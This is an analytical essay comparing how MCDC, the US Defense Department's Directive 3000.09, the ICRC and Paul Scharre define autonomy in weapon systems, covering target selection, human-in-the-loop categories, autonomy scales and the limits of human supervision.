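# How the Multinational Capability Development Campaign defined autonomy, compared with the US directive, British doctrine, the Red Cross and Paul Scharre

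## Why MCDC defined autonomous functions and not autonomous systems

The Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC) is a US-led programme in which armed forces and international organisations develop concepts, procedures and guidance for operations they may have to run together. In 2013 and 2014 one of its projects studied autonomy, which in this field roughly means a machine's capacity to carry out a task without a person directing it. Governments had just begun to debate weapons that might choose their own targets. In May 2014 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, held their first expert meeting on the subject without a common definition to work from. That October the MCDC project published guidance that advised officials against defining an "autonomous system" and gave them a definition of "autonomous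 functioning" instead.

### The programme and its guidance

According to Robinson's *Born Multinational* (2018), the US Joint Staff set up MCDC in 2013 to succeed Multinational Experimentation, which had concentrated on developing and testing concepts. The Joint Staff wanted the new programme to produce things that members could use. In each two-year cycle, members propose problems, recruit partners, and go ahead with a project if they find enough interest and resources. According to its own overview, MCDC limits its work to "non-materiel" solutions, such as planning guides, common procedures and training curricula. Contributors supply experts, facilities and money, while observers take part without committing resources. The programme has continued long after the autonomy project, and the British government added a new publication to its collection page, *Multinational Capability Development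 Campaign (MCDC)* (2017), in December 2024.

Nineteen nations, NATO and the European Union belonged to MCDC at the time, but only some of them joined its project on autonomy. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which works on the alliance's future capabilities, led the project. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States contributed. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union joined as observers, though the Dutch also contributed substantially. The United States and the United Kingdom already had their own definitions and kept them afterwards.

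The members divided the work into five studies. The NATO command took definitions and military operations, Switzerland took the law, the Czech Republic took technology, and the United States and the NATO command shared human factors and ethics. Lieutenant Colonel Artur Kuptel and the analyst Andrew Williams, both of the NATO command, wrote the final text, *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014). It is addressed to senior officials, industry and academics, and offers recommendations for governments to consider. These are not binding, even on the states that helped to write them, and do not necessarily reflect the official view of any one nation or organisation.

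Four other accounts of autonomy in weapons come from the same period. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, sorts machines by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. He and Michael Horowitz wrote a working paper on autonomy for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015). The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. It reissued the directive in January 2023, and Scharre (2023) has annotated the new text. The UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system in a 2011 note on the British approach to unmanned aircraft, and repeated the wording in its doctrine of August 2017. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, convened experts in Geneva in March 2014. By April 2015 it was defining autonomous weapons, for the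 UN talks, by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

### How the definitional study worked

The 2014 guidance gives the definitional study's conclusions without references. Williams and Scharre published the reasoning the following year in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO book for which Williams wrote the chapter on definitions. He had gathered existing definitions, mostly from public documents, including dictionaries and publications by standards bodies, NASA, and the American and British defence ministries. He looked for common themes, built a typology of the basic components of autonomy, and revised the results through several expert workshops.

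The study reviewed attempts to grade autonomy by level. The best-known scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Later schemes graded several activities separately. A team working for NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, gave a machine one of eight levels for each of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Williams thought the simple scales useful for explaining the idea to policy makers but too ambiguous for engineers, because they do not refer to specific functions. The more elaborate ones depend on how an analyst divides up a machine's functions, and they give no rule for a machine that scores high on one activity and low on another. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already concluded in 2012 that a system could be at more than one level at the same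 moment of a mission, which means that a single grade gives officials little information about a whole machine.

The typology has seven dimensions, which describe any autonomous "agent", animal or machine. The agent has goals that drive its behaviour. It senses its own internal state and the outside world, and interprets the raw input by turning it into a form it can use for decisions. It then "rationalises", by which Williams means that it weighs the information against its state, surroundings and goals using some defined logic, and generates possible courses of action. It decides by choosing among them, and evaluates the consequences against its goals and any outside constraints. It adapts by changing its internal state and any of these functions to reach its goals better next time.

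Experts at an MCDC workshop discussed the list of seven dimensions at length but could not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system. Williams gives two reasons why this is hard. First, autonomy is a relation that one can specify only by referring to particular conditions outside the agent, unlike colour, mass or temperature, which an object has by itself. Second, the seven dimensions are too broad. An insect has goals, senses its surroundings and chooses what to do, so a definition based only on the list would cover insects as well as aircraft.

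### The definition, clause by clause

The study defined autonomous functions, a narrower concept than autonomous systems. In paraphrase, a system, platform or piece of software functions autonomously when it can complete a task without human intervention, through behaviour that arises as its programming interacts with the outside world. The definition also describes that behaviour and the limits on it. Williams justifies each part of the wording.

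He chose "autonomous functioning in a system" because any defence system performs many functions, only some of which are autonomous, and because technology is very far from giving a machine the autonomy of an animal. He lists "system, platform, or software" separately because the platform is only the part that does the operational work, such as the aircraft, while the system also includes the crew, the control station and the communications. He includes software because the autonomous function often comes from it.

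The definition depends mostly on the phrase "without human intervention", which is the part Williams supports with the least argument. He writes only that it is a key criterion of autonomy. He does not say what counts as intervening, or whether a function is still autonomous when a person could step in and chooses not to.

The clause about programming and the environment solves the insect problem by excluding animals, which don't run computer programs. Computer scientists at the workshops suggested it, reasoning that machine autonomy, however one conceives of it, is ultimately a computer program interacting in some way with its environment.

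The next sentence allows a platform to carry out a task alone or share it with other parts of the system, since autonomy may let designers distribute functions more efficiently. It then lists behaviours that the task "may include": reasoning and problem solving, adaptation to unexpected situations, self-direction, and learning. Earlier drafts required the whole set of characteristics, but workshop participants preferred something more flexible. Williams explains that autonomous behaviour must show at least one item on the list, but the published wording does not quite require this, because "may include" also allows a task with none of them. He is particularly cautious about learning, because a machine may appear to learn without doing what a sentient creature does, and he leaves the line between learning and adaptation for further work.

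A further sentence lists what determines which functions are autonomous and how far operators can direct, control or cancel them: design trade-offs, the complexity of the mission, the operating environment, and law or policy. Williams wanted this sentence to tie autonomy to functions again, and to make clear that human control can vary a good deal for reasons outside the machine. For example, the same aircraft may fly under more human control on some days than on others.

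The definition ends by contrasting autonomous functions with automated ones, which also run without people but use fixed inputs, rules and outputs. Williams treats this contrast as optional, and concludes from it that most defence systems called "autonomous" when he wrote would be better described as automatic.

### The case against "autonomous system"

Kuptel and Williams's first objection to the older term is that autonomy literally means self-government. They reserve true autonomy for sentient and intelligent creatures, and say machines show at most "autonomous-like" functions, relative to a given level of human control and a given situation. They write that some officials understand this when they use the term, but others misapply it or become more cautious than they need to be.

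Another objection concerns the word "system", which defence engineers use for the total capability, including people. A Predator drone has nobody on board, but it depends on an operator and a large ground crew, so the platform is unmanned but the system is manned. Williams concludes that a completely autonomous defence system is impossible, because some human control is generally part of it. Systems also nest inside one another. A microchip can be part of a flight control system, which is part of an aircraft with its crew, which is part of a nation's defences. Williams therefore recommends stating the system's boundary each time. For example, he describes a machine that disarms improvised bombs as autonomous within high-level constraints set by staff at a control station, who monitor it as part of a larger bomb-defence system.

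Even a single modern military machine may have millions of functions, and calling it an "autonomous system" doesn't specify which of them run without people. An official who hears that an aircraft is autonomous cannot tell whether it navigates by itself or picks its own targets. The guidance gives navigation and fuel management as examples of functions in which a machine may be autonomous.

Kuptel and Williams object to the term "autonomous system" mainly because it singles out one feature above all the others. This draws attention away from the level of human control that is necessary and possible over a machine, which they consider the issue that matters for policy, law and engineering. They compare autonomy with radio. When radios were new, it may have made sense to speak of "radio-enabled" platforms. Now that practically every military system has a radio, the description is useless, and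 Williams expects "autonomy-enabled" to become useless too.

The comparison with radio explains why a label stops being useful once it applies to everything, but it gives less reason to drop the label while the feature is still unusual. Autonomy also differs from radio because an autonomous function may take over a decision from an aircraft's crew, which a new radio does not do. That difference is presumably why people wanted a special word, but it also supports the guidance's advice to name the decision as well as the machine.

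### Where the argument runs into trouble

The guidance describes autonomy in two ways that do not obviously match. In the introduction, Kuptel and Williams describe it as the extent to which a system, platform or function can operate "with varying levels of oversight by a human controller". By this description, autonomy comes in degrees, and a closely supervised machine has some of it. Four pages later, the formal definition requires a task to be completed "without human intervention", which reads like a test that a function passes or fails.

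The two can be reconciled with some effort. The pass-or-fail test may apply to a single task and the degrees to the whole machine, so that a drone navigates autonomously while a person controls everything else. Oversight also differs from intervention, since an operator can watch a function run from beginning to end without intervening. The sentence about directing, controlling or cancelling functions fits this reading, but Kuptel and Williams do not state it explicitly. If an air-defence battery fires by itself while an operator watches, ready to cancel, two ministries could apply the definition and still disagree in good faith about whether the battery functions autonomously.

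Williams also weakens the claim that no system can be wholly autonomous. Another of his boundary examples is a very small airborne device that looks for targets, adjusts its search to terrain and weather, and destroys itself when it loses power. He defines the system as the device alone and calls it "completely autonomous" once it has its initial instructions. The term can therefore be clear if the writer says where the system ends, which is a better argument for explicit boundaries than for giving up the term.

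A smaller problem is that he doesn't consistently follow his own objection to "system with autonomous capabilities". He says the phrase still makes autonomy something the system possesses, and that "autonomous functioning" avoids this. But his definition opens with "the ability of a system", and for everyday use he recommends "system with autonomous functions", which has the same grammar as the phrase he rejects.

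MCDC still used the term "autonomous systems" itself. The project's title was "Role of Autonomous Systems in Gaining Operational Access". After the pages on definitions, the legal and ethical sections of Kuptel and Williams repeatedly refer to "autonomous systems" and "autonomous weapon systems", not always in the same sense. A passage on criminal responsibility describes such systems as able to determine, pursue and change their course of action independently of real-time human control. A passage on ethics uses the literal sense and argues that they are "never truly autonomous" and so cannot disobey an illegal order as a soldier can. MCDC kept using the term after 2014, and Robinson lists a later project on "Counter Unmanned Autonomous Systems", also led by NATO's Allied Command Transformation.

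Kuptel and Williams foresaw this complaint. They write that ideally nobody would use the term "autonomous systems", but that it is too common for that to be practical. Instead, they ask officials to know its implications and to add text from the definition of autonomous functioning as a caveat in their documents, presentations and speeches. They follow this advice once, in the section on human factors, where they tell readers to understand autonomous systems as systems with autonomous functions. This is a sensible concession to ordinary usage, but it is less help to someone who reads a sentence from the legal section quoted in another document without the caveat.

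Research has supported this approach better than the guidance's own prose does. Three years later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adopted it in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), which takes its basic definition of autonomy from Williams and examines autonomy in weapon systems rather than autonomous weapon systems. SIPRI did so because human control and the machine's sophistication can both differ between functions, and an operator's control can change during a mission. Its researchers could therefore record 381 weapons and unarmed military robots with autonomous functions, going well beyond the few types that existing definitions might class as autonomous weapons. However, SIPRI also attributes to Williams a definition of an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent", which he was quoting from the British doctrine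 note.

### The three recommendations on definitions

Kuptel and Williams advise policy makers to use "extreme caution" with the word "autonomous", especially before a noun such as platform, system or robot. They recommend focusing less on the fact that a system has autonomous functions and more on the level of human control and accountability and the type of decision passed to the machine. This matters in practice for a coalition because nations have different rules about what machines may do within their borders, and partners need to know which functions are autonomous and which decisions the technology may make.

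The last recommendation is to engage national and international standards bodies so that they issue guidance on using the terms. NATO has produced definitions, but not of the kind its own command had favoured. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from states and international organisations. Its NATO entry defines an "autonomous system" as one that decides and acts to reach goals, within defined parameters, based on acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation. In the summary of its autonomy plan, NATO still lists a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems" among the outcomes it hopes its members will reach.

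## Which tasks count: the US directive and the Red Cross on selecting and attacking targets

MCDC's definition of autonomous functioning applies to any task, whether an aircraft is managing its own fuel or picking its own targets. Williams left the term "autonomous weapon" outside the scope of his study. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons by two tasks, selecting a target and attacking it, regardless of how the weapon reaches the target.

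Each choice suits its purpose. MCDC wrote for coalition partners, and even an unarmed aircraft that navigates by itself can cause trouble in a partner's airspace. The Department of Defense wanted to reduce "unintended engagements", uses of force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to target. A fault in target selection may kill the wrong people, which is worse than losing an aircraft to a fault in fuel management. The ICRC starts from the laws of war, which oblige attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. It singled out the tasks in which somebody has to make those judgements.

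### The American definitions of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, can choose targets and engage them "without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The word "further" implies that activating the weapon is itself a human intervention, so the definition excludes only intervention after that point. MCDC's phrase "without human intervention" does not make this allowance for activation.

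The directive's definition expressly includes human-supervised autonomous weapon systems. Their operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, for instance when the weapon malfunctions. These systems count as autonomous because they can carry on if nobody steps in. An air-defence battery that fires by itself while an operator watches is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive, whereas MCDC's definition leaves that case open.

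Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. As long as a person keeps control over the decision to select targets, the system may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, choose when to fire, and steer itself in the last part of its flight.

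The line between the two classes depends on what "selecting" means. The 2012 text defines target selection as the "determination" that a target or specific group of targets is to be engaged, which makes it a decision, separate from finding possible targets. If a computer detects twenty vehicles, ranks them and displays them on a screen, it has selected none of them in this sense. Selection happens when the operator picks one, or when the computer fires without the operator's approval.

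The US directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do, so one weapon can fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves and could carry out a whole mission, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. The directive deals with such cases mainly through intended use. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and need specific approval to go beyond that. This is workable inside one chain of command, but it is much harder for an outsider to check because it depends on procedures and settings that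 a photograph of the drone does not show.

### How homing missiles stay semi-autonomous

The Department of Defense explicitly classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although they resemble autonomous weapon systems in finding and hitting their targets without human intervention after launch. Armed forces have used such missiles for decades. The same class includes munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. For both, crews must rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that make it as likely as possible that "the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are those an operator has selected. The seeker is the missile's sensor, and the basket is the space it can search when it switches on.

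Suppose a crew fires a missile at a warship beyond the horizon. They choose the ship, estimate where it will be when the missile arrives, and set the missile's course and the point at which its seeker turns on. The missile then homes in on a ship it detects there, though it may be unable to distinguish the chosen ship from others. The crew selected the target by aiming, and how well they did so depends on what they knew about other ships nearby. If they fired the same missile into a busy strait with no particular ship in mind, the missile would select the target and would fall under the other definition.

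The phrase "selected by a human operator" therefore keeps an established family of weapons out of the more closely controlled class. I think this is defensible, because a person did choose the target. But the condition is a matter of probability, and the directive gives no figure for how high that probability must be.

### What the directive leaves out

The 2012 directive does not apply to cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed and unmanned platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (such as laser- or wire-guided ones), mines, or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version keeps these exclusions with minor wording changes and also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive otherwise covers weapons that apply non-lethal force or "non-kinetic" force, such as electronic jamming, as well as lethal weapons.

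Most of the directive's exclusions follow from its definition. An unguided bomb selects nothing, an operator steers a wire-guided missile, and an unarmed drone cannot engage a target. The exclusions of mines and cyber weapons do not clearly follow. Once armed, a mine explodes under whatever sets it off, with no further action by an operator, which is arguably selecting and engaging a target. The case is stronger for code that spreads through a network and disables the machines it recognises. The directive gives no reason for excluding either. Treaties already restrict mines, which may be part of the explanation, but excluding them leaves open whether a mine selects a target.

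### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the two classes and the test that separates them. Its most visible change is replacing "human operator" with "operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". The glossary still defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the new wording does not allow software to fill the role.

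A less noticeable change is in the definition of target selection, which went from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The new word fits poorly with the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which still allows the machine to identify *potential* targets. Only the qualifiers "potential" and "for engagement" separate that task from target selection. A hasty reader could conclude that any weapon with automatic target recognition now selects its own targets, but the rest of the text does not support that reading.

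The Department also defined "specific target group" for the first time, as a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The definition rules out an argument that an official could have made under the 2012 text, that whoever sends out a weapon to hunt a given type of target has already "selected" a group. That argument would have made almost any weapon semi-autonomous. For example, the Israeli Harpy is a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. An operator who sends it to attack whatever radars it finds has chosen a class, so the Harpy selects the individual target and counts as autonomous.

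The directive excludes broad classes outright, whereas Just Security infers from the examples only that they "could" be excluded, but its objection about the edges of a group is a good one. A brigade might launch a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks might scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the group that the commander selected, and so whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or obtain further input. That limits how long and how far the swarm may search, but it doesn't establish that a tank it finds belonged to the formation.

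The 2023 directive dropped a safeguard from the 2012 version, which required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not start selecting targets by themselves if they lost communications. The safeguard is arguably redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Still, a definition is weaker than a design requirement, and this requirement covered the situation in which the temptation to let the machine carry on is greatest.

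Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and had earlier written the CNAS paper with Scharre, told Breaking Defense that the reissue was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, agreed that the reissue revised the old policy without radically changing it, but complained that key terms were still ambiguous. This complaint is fair for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that weapons of both classes must meet but the directive never defines, though less so for target groups, where the new definition is a clear improvement.

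### The Red Cross's critical functions

The ICRC eventually settled on a similar pair of tasks. At its expert meeting in March 2014, it named four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 it had reduced these to two, selecting and attacking. It defined an autonomous weapon system as any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covered searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting targets, and attacking covered using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying them.

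In 2021 the ICRC recommended new treaty rules and described how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a vehicle. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. In its 2025 and 2026 papers, the ICRC still defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, which is close to the wording of the US directive.

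### How far the likeness goes

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense have not always meant the same thing by "select". In 2016 the ICRC specified in brackets that the word included searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The Department of Defense lists nearly all of these as tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself, and uses "select" only for choosing what to attack.

For many weapons this makes no difference. A drone that searches and tracks by itself but waits for a person to approve each attack is outside both definitions, because someone intervenes before it uses force. The missile fired over the horizon is harder to classify. It searches for, detects, tracks and strikes a ship with nobody intervening after launch, so it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the 2016 wording, while the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. The ICRC's 2021 description suggests it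 is not autonomous, since a crew that has picked out a particular ship knows the specific target. On this reading, the ICRC has moved towards the American position in substance as well as in wording.

The two still differ on mines, which the directive excludes and the ICRC has called rudimentary autonomous weapons. Mines fit the ICRC's description well enough, because a mine strikes in response to something in its surroundings and the person who laid it does not know whom it will hit or when. Whether such a simple device counts as "autonomous" depends on how capable one thinks the machine must be. The ICRC has an obvious reason to include mines, since the harm they have done to civilians is its best historical evidence of what happens when nobody chooses the victim.

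The largest difference is what happens once a weapon meets the definition. The United States requires extra approval. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before it is fielded. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish this senior review from the legal review of whether a weapon could be used lawfully, which the Pentagon has conducted since 1974. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but they still need legal review and testing.

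Several kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt from the review. In 2012 the main exemption was for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, but extends it to weapons located away from the base they defend and to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review for urgent military need. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

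The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes requirements for human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. An autonomous weapon that targets individual soldiers would therefore need approval from three officials under the US directive, but would be illegal under the treaty the ICRC proposes. This difference explains much of the care that each side takes over its wording. An overly broad definition in the directive would add some time to Pentagon reviews, while in a treaty it could outlaw missiles that many navies already own.

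The UN talks have used a version of the same pair of tasks. The draft text before the expert group in 2025 characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The "and/or" allows both the broad and the narrow sense of "select". According to Just Security, disagreement over the definition is one of the main reasons the talks have not met their goals.

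### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, because on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still listed revising the review requirements among the fashionable remedies for slow procurement. The January 2023 definitions are the safest to cite until a new text appears.

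Official descriptions of the directive can be inaccurate. The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities.

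Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, want the update to change the main definition. In *Defining Autonomy*, they propose to count any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system. This would include both drones and the software that chooses targets and directs them. They argue that this follows from the directive's own test, which concerns the human's role, not what the weapon is made of. The proposal would matter most for software the Pentagon does not now regard as a weapon, because the 2023 text excludes anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover a program that only recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves them hurriedly.

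## Where the human stands: Scharre's in, on and out of the loop

The American and Red Cross definitions combine a task, selecting and attacking targets, with the condition that no person intervenes once the weapon is running. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, separates the two. He argues that people use "autonomy" for three different things: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it takes over. These vary independently. For example, engineers can give a missile a much better sensor while its crew still chooses every target.

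### Three positions for the human

In Scharre's account, a human is in the loop when the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A human is on the loop when the machine performs the whole function by itself but someone monitors it and can step in if it fails. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. Scharre matches these positions to the terms "semiautonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous".

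Scharre presents the labels as common usage, and others had already applied them to weapons, including Human Rights Watch in a 2012 report. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reprints that report's wording, which differs slightly from Scharre's own. Human Rights Watch defines an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that attacks "without any human input or interaction", while Scharre defines it as one that people cannot stop. A drone with a working abort signal and nobody at the console is out of the loop under the Human Rights Watch definition, but under Scharre's only if an absent operator counts as unable to intervene.

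Scharre uses a toaster and a mine to show how little an official learns from the human's position alone. Both work by simple mechanical switches, and he places the human out of the loop for both once they are active. The mine is more dangerous only because its task is to blow people up rather than toast bread.

The toaster is a slightly loose example, because anyone in the kitchen can stop it early and so is on the loop until they leave the room. Scharre makes a similar point about a thermostat, which runs unsupervised once the householder goes out. The human's position therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the device.

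His third example is a driverless car, which drives itself although a person still chooses the destination and perhaps the route. For steering, the passenger is on the loop if the car has a wheel to grab and out of the loop if it has none. For the destination, the car waits for the passenger to decide. No single label fits the whole car, and Scharre concludes that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the task.

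He rejects the term "full autonomy" for the same reason, and prefers to ask whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular job. In 2015 he judged that an aircraft cut off from its controllers could already carry out surveillance, jam enemy signals or strike fixed targets programmed in advance, but would still need a human in the loop to attack targets it found along the way. Its controllers could be out of the loop for one task and in it for another during the same flight.

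### A shared origin

Scharre and MCDC both advise naming the function, and the US directive also defines its weapons by particular functions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on all three. Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He then edited the NATO book with Williams, which, according to its foreword, grew out of MCDC's project. In his own chapter, he cites the MCDC guidance when he recommends speaking of "autonomous functions", and Williams's chapter cites Scharre's three dimensions.

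Williams and Scharre use the same analogy. Williams compares "autonomous" with "radio-enabled", and Scharre writes that it would be strange to call an aircraft a "communications-enabled" platform. The MCDC guidance of October 2014 also lists the type of decision and the command relationship among the things officials should consider. Scharre published the same two items as dimensions of autonomy about four months later. It is not clear who had the idea first.

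None of this makes the distinction wrong. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that the Pentagon is willing to consider, yet it also sorted them by the human's role. That agreement supports the loop labels better than anything from MCDC or the directive.

### Human control without categories

MCDC and Scharre differ on how to treat the command relationship. Kuptel and Williams call the division of control between human and machine the most important trade-off in using these systems. They write that the necessary level of control depends on the situation, the law and the tolerable risk. They tell officials to consider the decision, the command relationship, the operating environment, the risk if the machine decides wrongly, and the military benefit of handing over the function. They also recommend that designers always include an option to scale human control up or down. But they provide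 no categories, so officials who weigh these factors have no agreed terms for the result.

Williams's study reviewed the many existing scales of autonomy. Defence officials wanted such scales partly to track whether their technology programmes were meeting their goals. Sheridan's ten-step scale is the simplest to work through. Its steps line up fairly well with the loop labels, though Williams does not make the match himself.

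| Step | What the computer does | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The human decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The human decides and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one | The human decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
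| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Out of the loop for that action |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Out of the loop for that action |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it decides to | Out of the loop for that action |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Out of the loop |

Suppose a missile is approaching a ship. At step 5, the ship's gun fires only if an officer approves. At step 6, she has a few seconds to stop the gun from firing. At step 7, she learns that it has fired. By then it is too late to stop that shot, but she may be able to prevent the next one if she has a way to switch the gun off.

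The numbers give only an order, so step 6 is not twice as autonomous as step 3. Williams also notes that the early steps are about who makes the decision, and the later ones about how the computer carries it out. Other linear scales combine even more factors. Bruce Clough's scale for unmanned aircraft runs from 0, for a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, for a fully autonomous one. An aircraft's level depends partly on its coordination with other aircraft and its awareness of the battlefield, so it could rise several levels while the same officer approved the same decisions. Scharre's separate dimensions are meant to prevent this confusion.

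A second group of scales grades several activities separately. The NASA scheme, for example, allows 4,096 combinations of levels across its four activities. Williams objects that these scales, like the linear ones, mix degrees of automation with degrees of autonomy, and that a scale of autonomy is meaningful only for a given function.

A third family takes account of the conditions in which a machine works. A group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divided a mission into subtasks, scored each for the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the role of the human, and combined the scores into weighted averages. Williams does not object to this method separately, but turns to the Defense Science Board's criticism of levels in general. Averaging is a problem for weapons because a drone that navigates under close supervision but fires by itself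 could get the same score as one that navigates by itself but asks permission to fire.

### The advice to drop levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had seen the military services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on competing definitions. It thought most of these definitions relied on a misreading of Sheridan. He meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment of a mission. Later planners treated them as successive goals for engineers, and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level throughout a mission.

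According to the task force, this led engineers to add functions to the computer when they should have been designing how people and computers would work together. The resulting machines coped badly with unforeseen conditions, and the services needed extra staff to compensate. The task force also thought that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. In its view, people supervise every system to some degree, and there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

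Instead of levels, it proposed looking at each design in three ways. The first is by rank, from the operator of a single vehicle to the commander of the mission. The second is by phase of the mission, because people and computers may exchange roles between take-off and landing. The third is by trade-offs, such as whether software that performs best in expected conditions will fail in unexpected ones. The first two add detail that the loop labels lack, since the labels do not specify which human is in the loop or when. For example, a drone's operator may be unable to stop an attack that a commander elsewhere can still cancel.

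Scharre approvingly cites the Board's rejection of levels, although in, on and out of the loop are three levels. The Board's criticism applies to them unless a writer uses them to describe one task at one point in a mission.

Writing for MCDC, Kuptel and Williams recommend that governments pursue "an agreed standard for expressing level of human control". Williams had criticised many scales, but those mostly graded the machine, and MCDC wanted to describe what people can do. For each function, a useful standard would have to record who can direct, limit or cancel it, how much time they have, and whether this changes during the mission. Scharre's labels cover only part of the first item.

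### Supervision in practice

Time matters most for weapons with a human on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz found in February 2015 that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with human-supervised autonomous modes. These include the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, the Dutch Goalkeeper, which protects against rockets and missiles at shorter range, and devices on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets. Twenty-five navies used the American Phalanx gun.

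The count may include countries that were still developing such weapons. Scharre and Horowitz write in one place that 30 countries "use" them, but in another that 30 "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa, for instance, appears among their selected examples only as the maker of a vehicle-protection system due in 2015. The count is also more than a decade old, so it is evidence that supervised weapons were already common then, but not of how many countries have them now.

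Armed forces use these modes because attacks can come too fast for a person to approve each shot, but that speed also makes supervision difficult. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can stop the weapon from continuing. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had gone further in 2013. He warned that supervisors may in practice be out of the loop because they have too little time, and too little access to the information behind the machine's decision, to override it.

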